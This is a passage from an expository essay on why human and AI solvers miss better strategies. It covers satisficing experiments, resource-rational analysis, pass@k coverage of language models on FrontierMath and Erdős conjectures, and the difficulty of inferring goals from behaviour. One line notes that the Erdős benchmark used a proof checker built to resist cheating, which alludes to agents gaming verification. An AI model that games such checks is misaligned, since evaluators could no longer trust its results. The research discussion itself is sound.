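| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

These levels correctly sorted about 86% of the decisions to stop or continue with simple sums and about 78% with complicated ones, compared with 50% for someone who stops at random. The fit was above 75% for most students but worse than chance for six of the 68. The other 62, or 82% of the original 76, met the first condition and at least matched chance on the second, which is a lenient standard.

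Caplin and colleagues considered two other explanations of the students' misses. One was that students searched for a fixed time and then took the best option they had found. In that case they would have stopped at about the same time whatever they had found, but those whose first selection was valuable stopped quickly, and those who switched most often took much longer. The other was that students examined every option but got the sums wrong. To fit the choices from forty simple sums, a typical error would have to be about $3.50, nearly as much as the average option was worth. Even with errors that large, the error model predicted that students would miss the best option in 25% of rounds, but they missed it in 38%. Such errors would also have made students switch to worse options more often than they did.

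The time limit still had some effect. Averaged over the six kinds of list, students failed to find the best option 33.7% of the time in the first experiment, which had no limit. A new group who did the same task with a two-minute limit failed 39.5% of the time. The main experiment had the same limit, but a late discovery was less likely to count, and students failed 43.6% of the time. So limited search probably explains some of the misses, but it can't explain most of them, because students failed so often without a limit.

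The record includes only options that students selected. A student who found a $12 option, worked through ten more without finding a better one and then submitted her choice looks the same in the record as a student who stopped as soon as she found it. The analysis treats both as having stopped at $12, so some of the apparent satisficers may have kept searching for a while and given up.

The order of search also affected which options students missed. About half (53%) worked from the top of the screen to the bottom, and the further down the best option was, the less likely they were to find it. In a smaller experiment with lists that mixed easy and hard sums, students tended to do the easy ones first. A satisficer who searches like this will often miss a good option because it is at the bottom of the list or takes more effort to evaluate.

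### Were the levels right?

Caplin and colleagues also worked out that, with no time limit, an optimal searcher in their task would follow the reservation-value formula above, with c equal to κ/q. Here κ is the cost of a moment's effort, and q is the chance that a moment's effort is enough to work out an option's value. Harder sums have a lower q, so each look costs more and the reservation level should fall, as the students' levels did.

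But the formula doesn't include the number of options. Another look is worth the same whether five options remain or thirty-five, so the level should be no higher for a long list than for a short one. The students nevertheless held out for more on longer lists.

The first experiment shows how large the discrepancy is, because the students had no deadline and only their final choice counted. Their estimated level with simple sums was $10.05 for ten options and $16.38 for forty. Given how the researchers distributed the values, the lower level is optimal if each look costs about 32 cents, and the higher level if it costs about 6 cents. It is hard to see why working out a sum should cost about a fifth as much when there are more sums on the screen.

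In the main experiment, a new find became less likely to affect the payment as a round went on, so an optimal searcher would have gradually lowered the level she would accept. Caplin and colleagues found little sign that students did this. They think the students may have been satisficing for Simon's original reason, using a rule of thumb that works tolerably well in many settings without fine-tuning it to each one. In everyday life, a long list may be worth exploring because it teaches you what is available. The students may have brought the habit of exploring long lists into the laboratory, although the instructions had already shown them how the values were distributed.

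It is less clear that people satisfice outside the laboratory. *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, a set of lecture slides by Dean (2017), examines online book purchases in a dataset covering 152,000 internet users. A satisficer should buy from the last shop she visits, unless she has visited them all, and a low price should make her less likely to continue. But some buyers went back to an earlier shop, and the prices they saw had no effect on whether they kept looking. Their behavior was better described as deciding in advance how many shops to visit. If such a buyer misses a cheaper copy elsewhere, the cause is closer to limited search than to satisficing.

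Dean warns that the data don't have much power to distinguish the two. He also had to infer prices in the shops where people didn't buy. On average, buyers paid $1.99 more than the lowest price at the shops they had visited. Neither satisficing nor a budget explains why a buyer would turn down a cheaper copy she had already seen, so some buyers may have cared about something other than price, such as delivery.

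Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus (2022) review further mixed evidence in *A simple satisficing model*. In one eye-tracking study, people kept searching after finding a satisfactory option, perhaps to confirm that they had chosen well. In earlier work, two of the three authors tested 944 possible satisficing rules on survey data and found that only a minority of respondents chose by such a rule. They also describe an analysis by Charles Manski in which a person's method depends on how much time and effort deliberation takes. She takes the first option she meets if deliberation takes too much, satisfices if it takes a moderate amount, and looks for the best option if it takes little or none.

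### Thinking as a cost

In Manski's analysis, a person can satisfice in one situation and optimise in another without changing what she wants. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to thinking in general. They start from the fact that time and attention spent on one decision are not available for the next. The best method h for making a decision is therefore the one with the highest value of

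E[u(result)] - E[cost of using h]

where u measures how good the result is. The cost depends on how long the method takes, how much of the solver's mental capacity it occupies, and what she could otherwise have done with them. The comparison includes only methods that a human brain can actually carry out. A method that gives slightly worse answers in much less time can easily come out ahead.

The reservation value z is a special case. The methods are the possible stopping levels, and z is the one that best balances results and costs.

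Simon had argued that people generally can't calculate the best level because they don't know how much time and effort further search will take. Lieder and Griffiths reply that they don't have to, because people get good methods mostly from evolution and learning, and can use them without knowing why they are good. But they accept that this requires enough experience or evolutionary pressure, and that people may do badly while they adapt to a new environment. A student who meets the water jars for the first time is in that position, so her usual stopping habits may suit the task poorly.

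To apply the approach, a researcher specifies the problem, the mental operations available and how much time or effort each one takes. She derives the best method from these assumptions, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two differ.

One application used bets whose payoffs stayed hidden until a participant clicked to reveal them. For problems where the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the others, a computer program searched for the best method and found a kind of satisficing that researchers had not described before. It looks only at what each bet pays in the most likely outcome and takes the first bet that pays enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this method specifically on the problems for which it is best. The program derived the method before anyone observed people using it, so nobody could have chosen the costs to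 fit what people did.

The approach can also show that people stop at the wrong time. In planning tasks, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between the quality of their decisions and the time they took. When people make quick perceptual judgments, such as whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, they tend to gather more evidence than is worth the time.

### Can a cost excuse any miss?

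A researcher can use this kind of explanation to excuse any miss if she is free to choose how much each look subtracts from the agent's payoff. In the example with values between 0 and 1, stopping at a value v is optimal if each look subtracts (1 - v)²/2. Someone who settled for 0.3 was therefore right to stop if each look subtracted 0.245, and any other stopping point can be justified in the same way.

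Several commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths's paper make this point. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complain that the approach doesn't limit what counts as a constraint. A constraint can be time in one study and memory or the effort of communicating in another, which makes it easy to invent an explanation for each result. They would prefer to use one measure for every task, namely how much information the mind can carry. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus say that in the extreme the claim is meaningless, because everything a brain does is constrained by the way it is built. They also doubt that people trade effort against results very well, because people often suffer large losses they could have foreseen when they are too impatient to think, as when hundreds died taking selfies.

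Lieder and Griffiths had anticipated much of this. They say that people's methods have to be optimal given their actual limits, not hypothetical ones. Ideally, researchers should measure those limits separately, for example with tests of processing speed or working memory. If they have to estimate a cost from the behaviour they want to explain, they should judge the model by how well it predicts other behaviour. Lieder and Griffiths concede that this is difficult and that their models can be hard to refute in practice. One reason, according to Cvetomir Dimov's commentary, is that even a simple task uses several mental processes at once, so it is hard to measure one without a good model of the others.

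Their reply seems right, and researchers can use its second part even without a direct measure of effort. Suppose we estimate the cost of examining one sum from Caplin and colleagues' lists of ten simple sums. The same cost should apply to their lists of forty, because the sums are equally hard. At that cost, students should stop at about $10 on the longer lists, but they held out for about $16. The claim that these students stopped optimally can therefore be tested, and the data count against it. The data don't rule out the looser claim that they stopped at a level of some kind.

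Assumptions about what a solver expects to find need the same discipline as assumptions about the effort of searching, because a solver who expects to find nothing has no reason to look, however little effort it takes. Suppose a student working on the jars wants to finish quickly. The recipe takes her 18 seconds, a short method would take 8, and checking for one takes 3. Checking could save her 10 seconds, so it is worthwhile only if she thinks she has more than a 30% chance of finding a short method. If she checked during each of five practice problems and found nothing, she might reasonably put the chance at about one in seven, using Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials. She would then be right to stop checking, but she would miss every short method that came later and have no way of noticing that the problems had changed.

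This defence is much weaker for the students who traced Shulman's mirror mazes. If the long path took two minutes and a look at the maze took five seconds, looking would be worthwhile unless a student thought the chance of a shorter path was below about 4%. Some students may have been that sure there was no shorter path, but method fixation would also explain why they didn't look. An experimenter could test this by timing a look and asking students, before they start a maze, how likely they think a shorter path is.

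## Third explanation: the search was too short to reach the better strategy

A solver who is still trying other combinations of jars when the minute ends has the right goal and hasn't settled for the recipe, so she missed the better strategy only because she ran out of time.

This explanation is most convincing when the task makes the other two unlikely, as computer-checked mathematics largely does. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave AI agents 68 unsolved conjectures, most posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. To settle one, an agent had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A partial proof earned nothing, so an agent had no good-enough result to stop at. It was also unlikely to pass without a real proof, because the researchers used a checker designed to resist cheating.

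Each agent had one attempt per conjecture and could spend up to $300 on it. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two. None of its other 66 attempts had produced an accepted proof by the time it had spent $300, but the researchers had metered it at about half its real price, so the attempts continued. One of them went on to disprove a conjecture from 1931, at a cost of $405. With a correct meter, that attempt would have ended as a failure, about $100 short of success. (The agent could see the faulty meter, so it might have paced itself differently with a correct one.)

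### Attempts, depth and pruning

A search can be too short because the solver makes too few attempts, doesn't look far enough ahead, or discards the right branch too early.

The number of attempts matters when each has some chance of success. The Erdős–Sós conjecture is about the shapes that any dense enough network must contain. In further trials, GPT-6 Astra proved it in one of three attempts. The trials varied in budget and set-up, but someone who saw only a failed attempt might have concluded that the model couldn't prove the conjecture.

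Search depth matters when the better strategy is rewarded only after several steps. If a planner has three options at each step, there are 81 sequences of four steps and 243 of five. A planner who can examine 100 sequences can therefore look four steps ahead, and a strategy whose reward comes at the fifth may look no better to her than one that leads nowhere. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that wants a gem behind locked doors. The agent wants the gem throughout, but it uses up its first key to get closer and then gets stuck because it needed to collect two other keys.

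More attempts of the same depth may not help an agent whose search is too short. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) distinguish between letting a language model work longer on one attempt and running several attempts side by side. Side-by-side attempts helped most when the model only had to answer a question, and least when it worked step by step in a persistent environment, such as when repairing software. Lack of depth can't explain why someone misses the short method in the water-jar problems, since that method takes two steps and the recipe takes four.

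Pruning means dropping a branch without following it to the end. A chess player who drops every line that loses her queen will never see a checkmate that requires sacrificing her queen. Some pruning is safe. For example, in *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026) use a program to discard moves that break the rules of a task and merge differently worded replies that amount to the same move.

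Pruning branches by how they look is riskier. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, the planner chooses which position to explore next with probability proportional to exp(-f/γ), where f is the estimated total cost of a plan through that position and γ sets how random the choice is. If γ = 1 and the correct branch looks five steps longer than its only rival, the planner picks it less than 1% of the time, though a long enough search will probably reach it. If a planner never returns to a discarded branch, however large its search budget, the problem is its pruning rule, not the length of its search.

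### What more attempts can do

Suppose each attempt finds the strategy with probability p, whatever happens in the others. An attempt fails with probability 1 - p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 - p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, which researchers call coverage or pass@k, is therefore

1 - (1 - p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of finding the better strategy, the chance of finding it at least once is 18% in ten attempts and 87% in a hundred. So a solver who would probably succeed within a hundred attempts will usually fail in all of the first ten.

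A small p often comes from a long chain of steps. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives the example of a ten-step problem where a model gets each step right half the time. The model solves the whole problem once in 1,024 attempts on average and needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. If it got each step right 70% of the time, p would be about 0.028 and it would need only about 25 attempts for the same chance.

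The formula fails when similarities between attempts make them succeed or fail together. A solver who starts every attempt with the biggest jar, for example, is hardly making a new attempt each time. If every attempt is a copy of the first, a hundred attempts are no more likely to succeed than one.

The same thing happens when p varies and we use its average. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.04 and the other half have p = 0. The average is still 0.02, but coverage can't rise above 50%.

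| Attempts | Every problem has p = 0.02 | Half have p = 0.04, half have p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% |

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that if p varies, using the average p in the formula overestimates coverage for any k above 1. They also checked whether a small Llama 3.2 model had good and bad sessions on the same mathematics problem. It hardly did, so its variation in p came almost entirely from differences between problems. The model still repeated itself, typically giving only about thirteen different answers in 256 attempts at a problem. This repetition doesn't invalidate the formula, but it can make p very small.

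Variation in p also changes the shape of the curve. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that if a benchmark has enough problems with very small p, the unsolved share after k attempts falls roughly as k^(-α), where α depends on how common those problems are. With α = 0.5, the total number of attempts must quadruple each time the unsolved share halves. With a single fixed p, each halving takes the same number of extra attempts.

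If p = 0, the formula gives zero for every k, so limited search can't be the explanation. The miss is due to method fixation if the solver could find the strategy once steered away from a familiar method, and to inability otherwise. But nobody can observe that p is exactly zero. After k failures in a row, values above about 3/k are implausible, because a solver with p = 3/k would fail all k times only about 5% of the time, but smaller values remain possible.

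### Repeated attempts by language models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 32 times on 290 problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers are almost impossible to guess. A single run solved 29% of the problems on average, and the 32 runs together solved 46%. The first doubling of attempts added 5.4 percentage points and the last added only 1.5, so Epoch AI estimated that the share of problems solved would level off below 50%. To check this, it gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no run had solved, and all 1,000 attempts failed.

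A new tool led to more new solutions than extra attempts did. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved, while GPT-5's 32 runs added only one.

These limits were specific to the models of 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that ten runs of that later model solved 38% of the problems in the hardest tier, and that one run solved a problem no model had solved before. A single attempt can also understate what a model can do. In Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, only one of eleven attempts at a seven-step problem reached the correct answer, although the attempts together contained most of the ideas needed.

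Other failures look much more like inability. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) reanalysed records of 10,000 attempts by Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, at each of 140 programming-contest problems. The model never solved 87 of them, so for any one of those problems, p is probably below 0.03%.

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but a solver who has to give one answer must also recognise the right one. Bay and Yearick found that 256 attempts by the small Llama model included a correct answer to 88% of the problems, but its most common answer was correct for only 45%. For the other 43% of problems, the search had reached a correct answer, so a system that returned the most common answer would have failed for some reason other than too little search. More attempts can even make such failures more likely, because they make it more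 certain that a popular wrong answer will be the most common one.

### Inferring the goal and the budget together

An observer often sees what a solver did but not how long it searched. If an agent in a maze heads for a blue star although an orange one is also there, it may prefer blue, or it may want orange but not have found a route to it. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) presents a method for inferring both an agent's goal and how much it can search.

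Most earlier models treated errors as random noise. In a Boltzmann model, the probability that an agent takes action a in situation s is proportional to exp(β·R(s, a)), where R is the true value of the action and β is how reliably the agent picks better actions. If heading for orange is worth 2, heading for blue is worth 1, and β = 1, the agent heads for orange 73% of the time. As long as the best route to orange is equally long, this probability is the same whether the route is obvious or takes a lot of planning to find, because the formula doesn't account for the difficulty of finding it.

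The latent inference budget model replaces the noise with a search that stops early:

1. The researcher chooses a planning algorithm that improves its answer step by step and can stop after any step. In a maze, each step might look one move further ahead.
2. She assumes that before each move the agent draws a budget β, runs the algorithm for β steps and acts on the result. Each agent or group i has its own distribution of budgets, p(β | η_i), where η_i stands for the numbers that describe the distribution.
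3. For any guess about the goals R and the budgets, she calculates how probable each observed move was, averaging over the budgets the agent might have had: P(a | s) = Σ p(β | η_i) · π(a | s; R, β). Here π is the probability that the algorithm chooses a after β steps.
4. A computer adjusts the goals and the budget distributions together until the observed moves are as probable as possible.

The third step requires only one run to cover all the budgets, because a twenty-step search produces the results of every shorter search along the way.

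A researcher can learn little from one move toward the blue star. But if the agent goes to orange when the route is easy to find, and to blue only when the route to orange is hard to find, its behavior fits a preference for orange with a small search budget, not a simple preference for blue.

Jacob and colleagues first tested the model on maze routes generated by computer agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The model predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model, and recovered their search budgets almost perfectly. This shows that the method can work, but the test was easy because the agents used the same kind of search that the model assumes.

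The second test used nearly 47,000 rounds of a communication game between people. A speaker sees three colours and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. The speaker can just name the colour or can first think about how a listener would take the name, and the budget is the number of steps of such thinking. The budget model predicted the intended colour about as well as the noise model did (84.0% against 83.9% with players grouped by skill, 82.7% against 83.5% with rounds grouped by difficulty), but its budgets made more sense. They went beyond simple naming only in the hardest rounds. When players were grouped by skill, the model estimated that the least successful pairs only named the colour, while better pairs used both approaches.

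In chess, the budget was the number of positions a player's search explored. The model predicted about 44.2% of players' moves, compared with 42.1% for a model without search and 43.6% to 43.8% for one that varied how far players trusted their first impressions. The inferred budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player wanted to win, used a separate set of games to learn how to value positions, and only then estimated the budgets, so they didn't infer goals and budgets together here.

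The link with time is the best evidence that the inferred budgets reflect how long players searched, because the clock is a limit set by someone else. The link with rating is harder to interpret, since stronger players may search more cleverly as well as longer. The link with the opponent's rating suggests that players partly choose how much to search. The model estimates how long a player searched but not why she stopped, so it may be unable to distinguish a satisficer who was content after ten positions from a player who ran out of time after ten. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' earlier model has the same ambiguity, because they describe its budget as the persistence of a planner who may choose to give up after any position.

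In more recent work on language models, researchers usually set the search budget and measure how well the model uses it. Astorga and colleagues do this by inverting the coverage formula. If a search with budget B finds a good solution with probability P, then each unit of budget has an effective success rate of 1 - (1 - P)^(1/B). One divided by this rate is the effective branching factor, which is lower when the search is better directed. A model that succeeds half the time with a budget of 100 has a factor of about 145, as if it were picking at random among 145 options of which one was good.

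They also prove a limit on what any search can achieve. If about a million candidates are equally likely to be the best solution, a search that succeeds half the time must gain at least nine bits of information about which one it is, as much as nine well-chosen yes-or-no questions can provide. As tasks grow, a solver therefore needs a larger budget or more information from each unit of it.

### Can too little search explain any failure?

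Even random typing would eventually produce a proof of any provable conjecture, so anyone can blame a failed attempt to prove one on too short a search. Astorga and colleagues' branching factor can't explain the success rate, because they calculate it from that rate.

The claim can be shown false once it includes a value for p. If GPT-5 had a 2% chance per attempt on each of the ten FrontierMath problems it kept failing, the chance that all 1,000 extra attempts would fail was about two in a billion, so we can reject that value. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, they would all have failed 37% of the time, so the failures don't rule that value out. A defender can always propose a smaller p, but at 0.1% GPT-5 would already need about 700 attempts for an even chance of solving one problem. If p is small enough, no reasonable number of attempts would reach the strategy, and the miss is due to inability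 by definition.

A stronger test is to predict the whole curve before increasing the budget. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, try to do this from a limited number of attempts. Singh and Singh examined how far the data alone can support such a forecast. Using the Llama 3 records for MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and CodeContests (programming), they calculated what share of problems could remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, given the results of 16 or 64 attempts per problem.

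| Model and problems | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts | Share unsolved at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| Llama 3 70B, CodeContests | 50% to 78% | 71% | 71% |

Sixteen attempts can barely distinguish hard problems from nearly hopeless ones. A problem with p = 0.001 and one with p = 0.0001 will both almost certainly remain unsolved after sixteen attempts. After 1,000, the first remains unsolved 37% of the time and the second 90%. Adding more problems doesn't fix this, because each still gets only sixteen attempts. Singh and Singh also calculated the ranges as if they had an unlimited supply of similar problems. With a hundred or so, the uncertainty is much larger.

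A forecaster can narrow the range by assuming a particular distribution of difficulty across problems, but the forecast then depends on that assumption. Singh and Singh tried the beta distribution, which Kazdan and colleagues favour. Even when fitted to 64 attempts per problem, it overestimated the unsolved share on MATH by a third or more and underestimated the share on GSM8K by a factor of about 200. The GSM8K estimate was too low because all but one of the problems were fairly easy and the smooth curve did not capture the exception.

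So the reply to the objection holds only within limits. Someone who blames a short search can't make a real prediction from a handful of failures, but she can if she has tried each problem often enough and doesn't extrapolate too far.

The Erdős conjectures show how little we can conclude from a handful of attempts. Counting the extra trials, GPT-6 Astra settled five of the 68. It made between two and five full attempts at 56 of the others and failed every time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a running list of results, shows 17 solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. At least a dozen of the conjectures Astra had failed to settle were therefore solvable. A proof by another solver shows that a strategy existed, but not that Astra could have found it with a larger budget.

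## Why the final choice cannot decide between them, and which tests can

Suppose all we have from the water-jar solver is her written answer, 49 - 23 - 3 - 3. She would have written the same thing whether she was following the taught formula for its own sake, was content with the first correct answer, or had run out of time while looking for a shorter one.

An observation multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of its probabilities under each. All three explanations make the recipe nearly certain, so the ratios are close to 1 and the sheet of paper barely changes the odds. Ten more sheets of problems she solved under the same conditions wouldn't help, because each explanation predicts the recipe there too.

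### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function R represents what she wants by giving a value to every action in every situation. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and includes all her skill, biases and limits. Her policy π lists what she would do in every situation, so p(R) = π.

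Someone who knows the jar solver's policy π completely can predict everything she does, but still has to work out which part of it comes from her planner p and which from her reward function R. The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. The jar solver may therefore want the fewest pours, the most pours, or a 49-unit jar that stays full, since for each goal some planner would make her write the same recipe.

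The theorem implies that acting on the inferred goal is risky. Whatever an assistant does for the solver, she might have a goal under which that action loses at least half as much as the worst possible choice could lose.

When many explanations fit, the usual advice is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. They then construct three planner-reward pairs that are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be. Applied to the jars, the three pairs are as follows.

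| Pair | What the solver wants | How she chooses her pours |
|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing, since every pour is worth 0 | She follows the recipe whatever she wants |
| (p_g, R_π) | The pours she actually makes, each worth 1, while all others are worth 0 | She takes whichever pour is worth most at that moment |
| (-p_g, -R_π) | To avoid the pours she actually makes, each worth -1, while all others are worth 0 | She takes whichever pour is worth least at that moment |

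In the first pair, the solver is a mechanism without goals. In the second, she plans perfectly and wants only to carry out the recipe, which is the extreme case of proxy fixation. In the third, she hates every pour she makes because she always acts against her preferences.

These pairs are simple because they contain little besides the behaviour itself. Any pair that explains her behaviour must hold enough information to reproduce it, since running the planner on the reward function gives π. No pair can therefore be much simpler than π. Each of the three pairs is π plus a short instruction, such as "ignore the goal", so it is close to that minimum.

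If the solver wants the fewest pours but her attention keeps going to the biggest jar, a sensible explanation has to specify how strongly the jar attracts her, on which problems, and which of her pours were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this extra information makes sensible explanations more complex than the three degenerate ones, though they offer this as a conjecture, not a theorem. As evidence that the information isn't already in the behaviour, they point out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that one person may change her mind about which decisions are rational.

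Their result about opposite goals doesn't depend on the conjecture. Suppose one solver wants the fewest pours but searches too briefly. A second solver wants the most pours, but her planner treats every goal as its opposite and searches just as briefly, so she writes the same thing on the paper. The second description is hardly any longer than the first, so we can't tell even whether a solver wants few pours or many by preferring the simpler description.

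These results depend somewhat on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is the single character 0. They hold for languages that can express operations such as negation briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch why counting a program's running time as part of its complexity wouldn't help. For example, the planner that ignores its goal takes hardly any longer to run than the behaviour itself.

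### The same problem in economics

The economists Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015) prove a parallel result about satisficing in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*. They consider a person with fixed preferences and a fixed aspiration level who may look through her options in a different order each time. If nothing restricts the order, any record of choices fits this description, because we can assume that every option is above her level and that she always chose the first one she looked at. On this account, a solver who uses the recipe on Monday and the short method on Tuesday thought of them in a different order each day.

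Limited search can also explain any set of choices if we can't see the search, because the person may have picked the best option she had found. In Caplin and Dean's *Economic Insights from "Neuroeconomic" Data* (2008), for example, a person who chooses x over y on one occasion and y over x on another may just not have noticed x the second time.

Caplin and colleagues note that choices can be used to test satisficing only if the order of search never changes. But suppose a solver always considers methods a, b and c in that order, and both a and b are good enough for her. She will use a whenever it is available, b when a isn't, and c only when she has nothing else. Someone who examined all three and preferred a to b and b to c would make the same choices, so her choices can't show that she stopped early.

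Aguiar and colleagues get a usable test from a weaker assumption, that every option has some chance of being the first one a person looks at. A satisficer will then sometimes choose each satisfactory option whenever it is available. Suppose she switches between *b* and *c* when they are her only options. Both must be good enough for her, so she should still sometimes choose *b* when *a* is also available. If she always chooses *a*, she isn't a satisficer of this kind.

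Passing the test doesn't prove that a person is a satisficer. Aguiar and colleagues point out that someone who examines every option and is indifferent between the top ones would make the same choices without having stopped early. If the experimenter asked for the fewest pours, but she is indifferent between the recipe and the short method because she only wants a correct answer, she has a proxy objective. So even the improved test can fail to distinguish satisficing from the proxy explanation.

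### What gets round the theorem

People routinely judge what others want and how well they are pursuing it, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. We then need to find some that we can defend.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) examines several candidate assumptions. One is that a person plans the same way on similar tasks. This is reasonable for a series of jar problems, but it isn't enough, because on every problem in the series a perfect solver who wants the fewest pours behaves like a perfectly bad solver who wants the most. Adding the assumption that the person is fairly good at getting what they want rules out the second solver.

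Another way is to know what she wants on some of the tasks, perhaps because we pay her for it. We can learn how she plans from those tasks and apply this to the others. Caplin, Dean and Martin similarly assumed that the students in their experiment with sums wanted more money. In Shah and colleagues' tests with simulated agents, learning the planner from data could work better than assuming the wrong one. But they had to represent the planner with a neural network, and its inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning.

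A defensible assumption about the planner can still be slightly wrong. According to Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), even a very mild error of this kind can lead to a very large error about the goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) also proves that this can happen, at least for tasks with continuous actions, but the proof uses a contrived bias that affects exactly the actions the observer sees.

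Hong and colleagues also identify a condition under which the expected squared error about the goal is at most a fixed multiple of the error about the planner. Roughly, if raising the value of one thing makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. For example, if you already choose chocolate over vanilla, better chocolate shouldn't make you switch to vanilla. Their experiments with grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, some using recordings of real people, fitted this more hopeful result. But they assume that the right planner would point to a single goal, and on CoinRun's original training levels it would not have.

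*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites earlier work in which combining several environments reduced this second kind of ambiguity, much as moving the coin did. But no number of environments is guaranteed to remove the ambiguity in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

For the same reason, the theorem still applies if all we add is an experiment. The policy π already includes what the solver would do with five minutes instead of one. If she uses the short method when she has five minutes, her search may have been too short when she had one, but she would behave identically if she wanted to follow the recipe on one-minute problems and to use the fewest pours on five-minute problems.

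The experiment reduces how much we have to assume. We need only suppose that four extra minutes don't change what a solver wants, which is much easier to defend than a complete account of how she thinks. If the experimenter assigns time budgets at random, we can also expect the two groups to have wanted the same things beforehand, apart from chance differences. An instruction such as "find the best solution" requires more care, because it may raise a solver's aspiration level but may also correct her idea of what the task is.

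The theorem's policy also leaves out the steps between the problem and the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a full house in a poker game against Bob. She can lose only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she is probably ahead, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he is ahead. If we could read her algorithm, we could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

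But that works only if we know what the parts of the algorithm represent, and for a brain or a neural network we have to assume this too. Records of what a solver wrote or said along the way have a similar limit. If we count each recorded thought as an action, the theorem applies to the longer record too. The records still help, because an explanation that fits the answer may need very odd assumptions to fit the thoughts. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence and judges an agent's behaviour against both the agent's beliefs and the facts. An agent that heads for a dead end because it believes the exit is there may have the right goal.

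Assumptions like these let us compare a short list of explanations for one miss. We still can't learn everything the solver wants, and we may not be able to predict what she would do elsewhere. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show that an agent's past behaviour gives only bounds on what it will do in new environments, even if we assume that an internal model of the world guides it.

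### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the main predictions for a solver who has missed a strategy. "Better" means she uses the better strategy more often. Each column assumes that there is only one cause and that the test changes only what the experimenter intended.

| Test | Proxy fixation | Satisficing | Limited search | Method fixation | Inability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger budget | No better, possibly worse | Little change | Better | Little change | No change |
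| Cheaper search | No better | Better if her level rises | Better if the budget now covers more looks | Little change | No change |
| "Find the best solution" | Little change unless she had misread the task | Better | Little change | Slightly better | No change |
| Being shown the better strategy | Declines it | Usually takes it | Takes it | Takes it, often with surprise | Can't use it, or could not have found it |
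| Removal of the first solution | Looks for another way to serve the proxy | Takes the next good-enough solution | Better only if this saves time | Much better | Still fails |
| Stopped before the budget ran out? | Either | Yes | No | Either | Either |

In the first row, four of the five explanations predict little or no improvement when the solver has more time. She spends the extra time on her proxy, leaves it unused, goes over the familiar method again, or lacks the ability to benefit from it. Little or no improvement after a large increase in time is therefore good evidence against limited search, but it does little to distinguish the other four explanations.

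Making search easier can help both a satisficer and a solver whose search was too short. A satisficer who adjusts her standard to the effort of searching will raise it and look further. If each look also takes less time, a solver with a fixed number of minutes can fit in more of them. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by making each look easier while keeping the number of looks the same, because a solver who was already using every look would then gain nothing.

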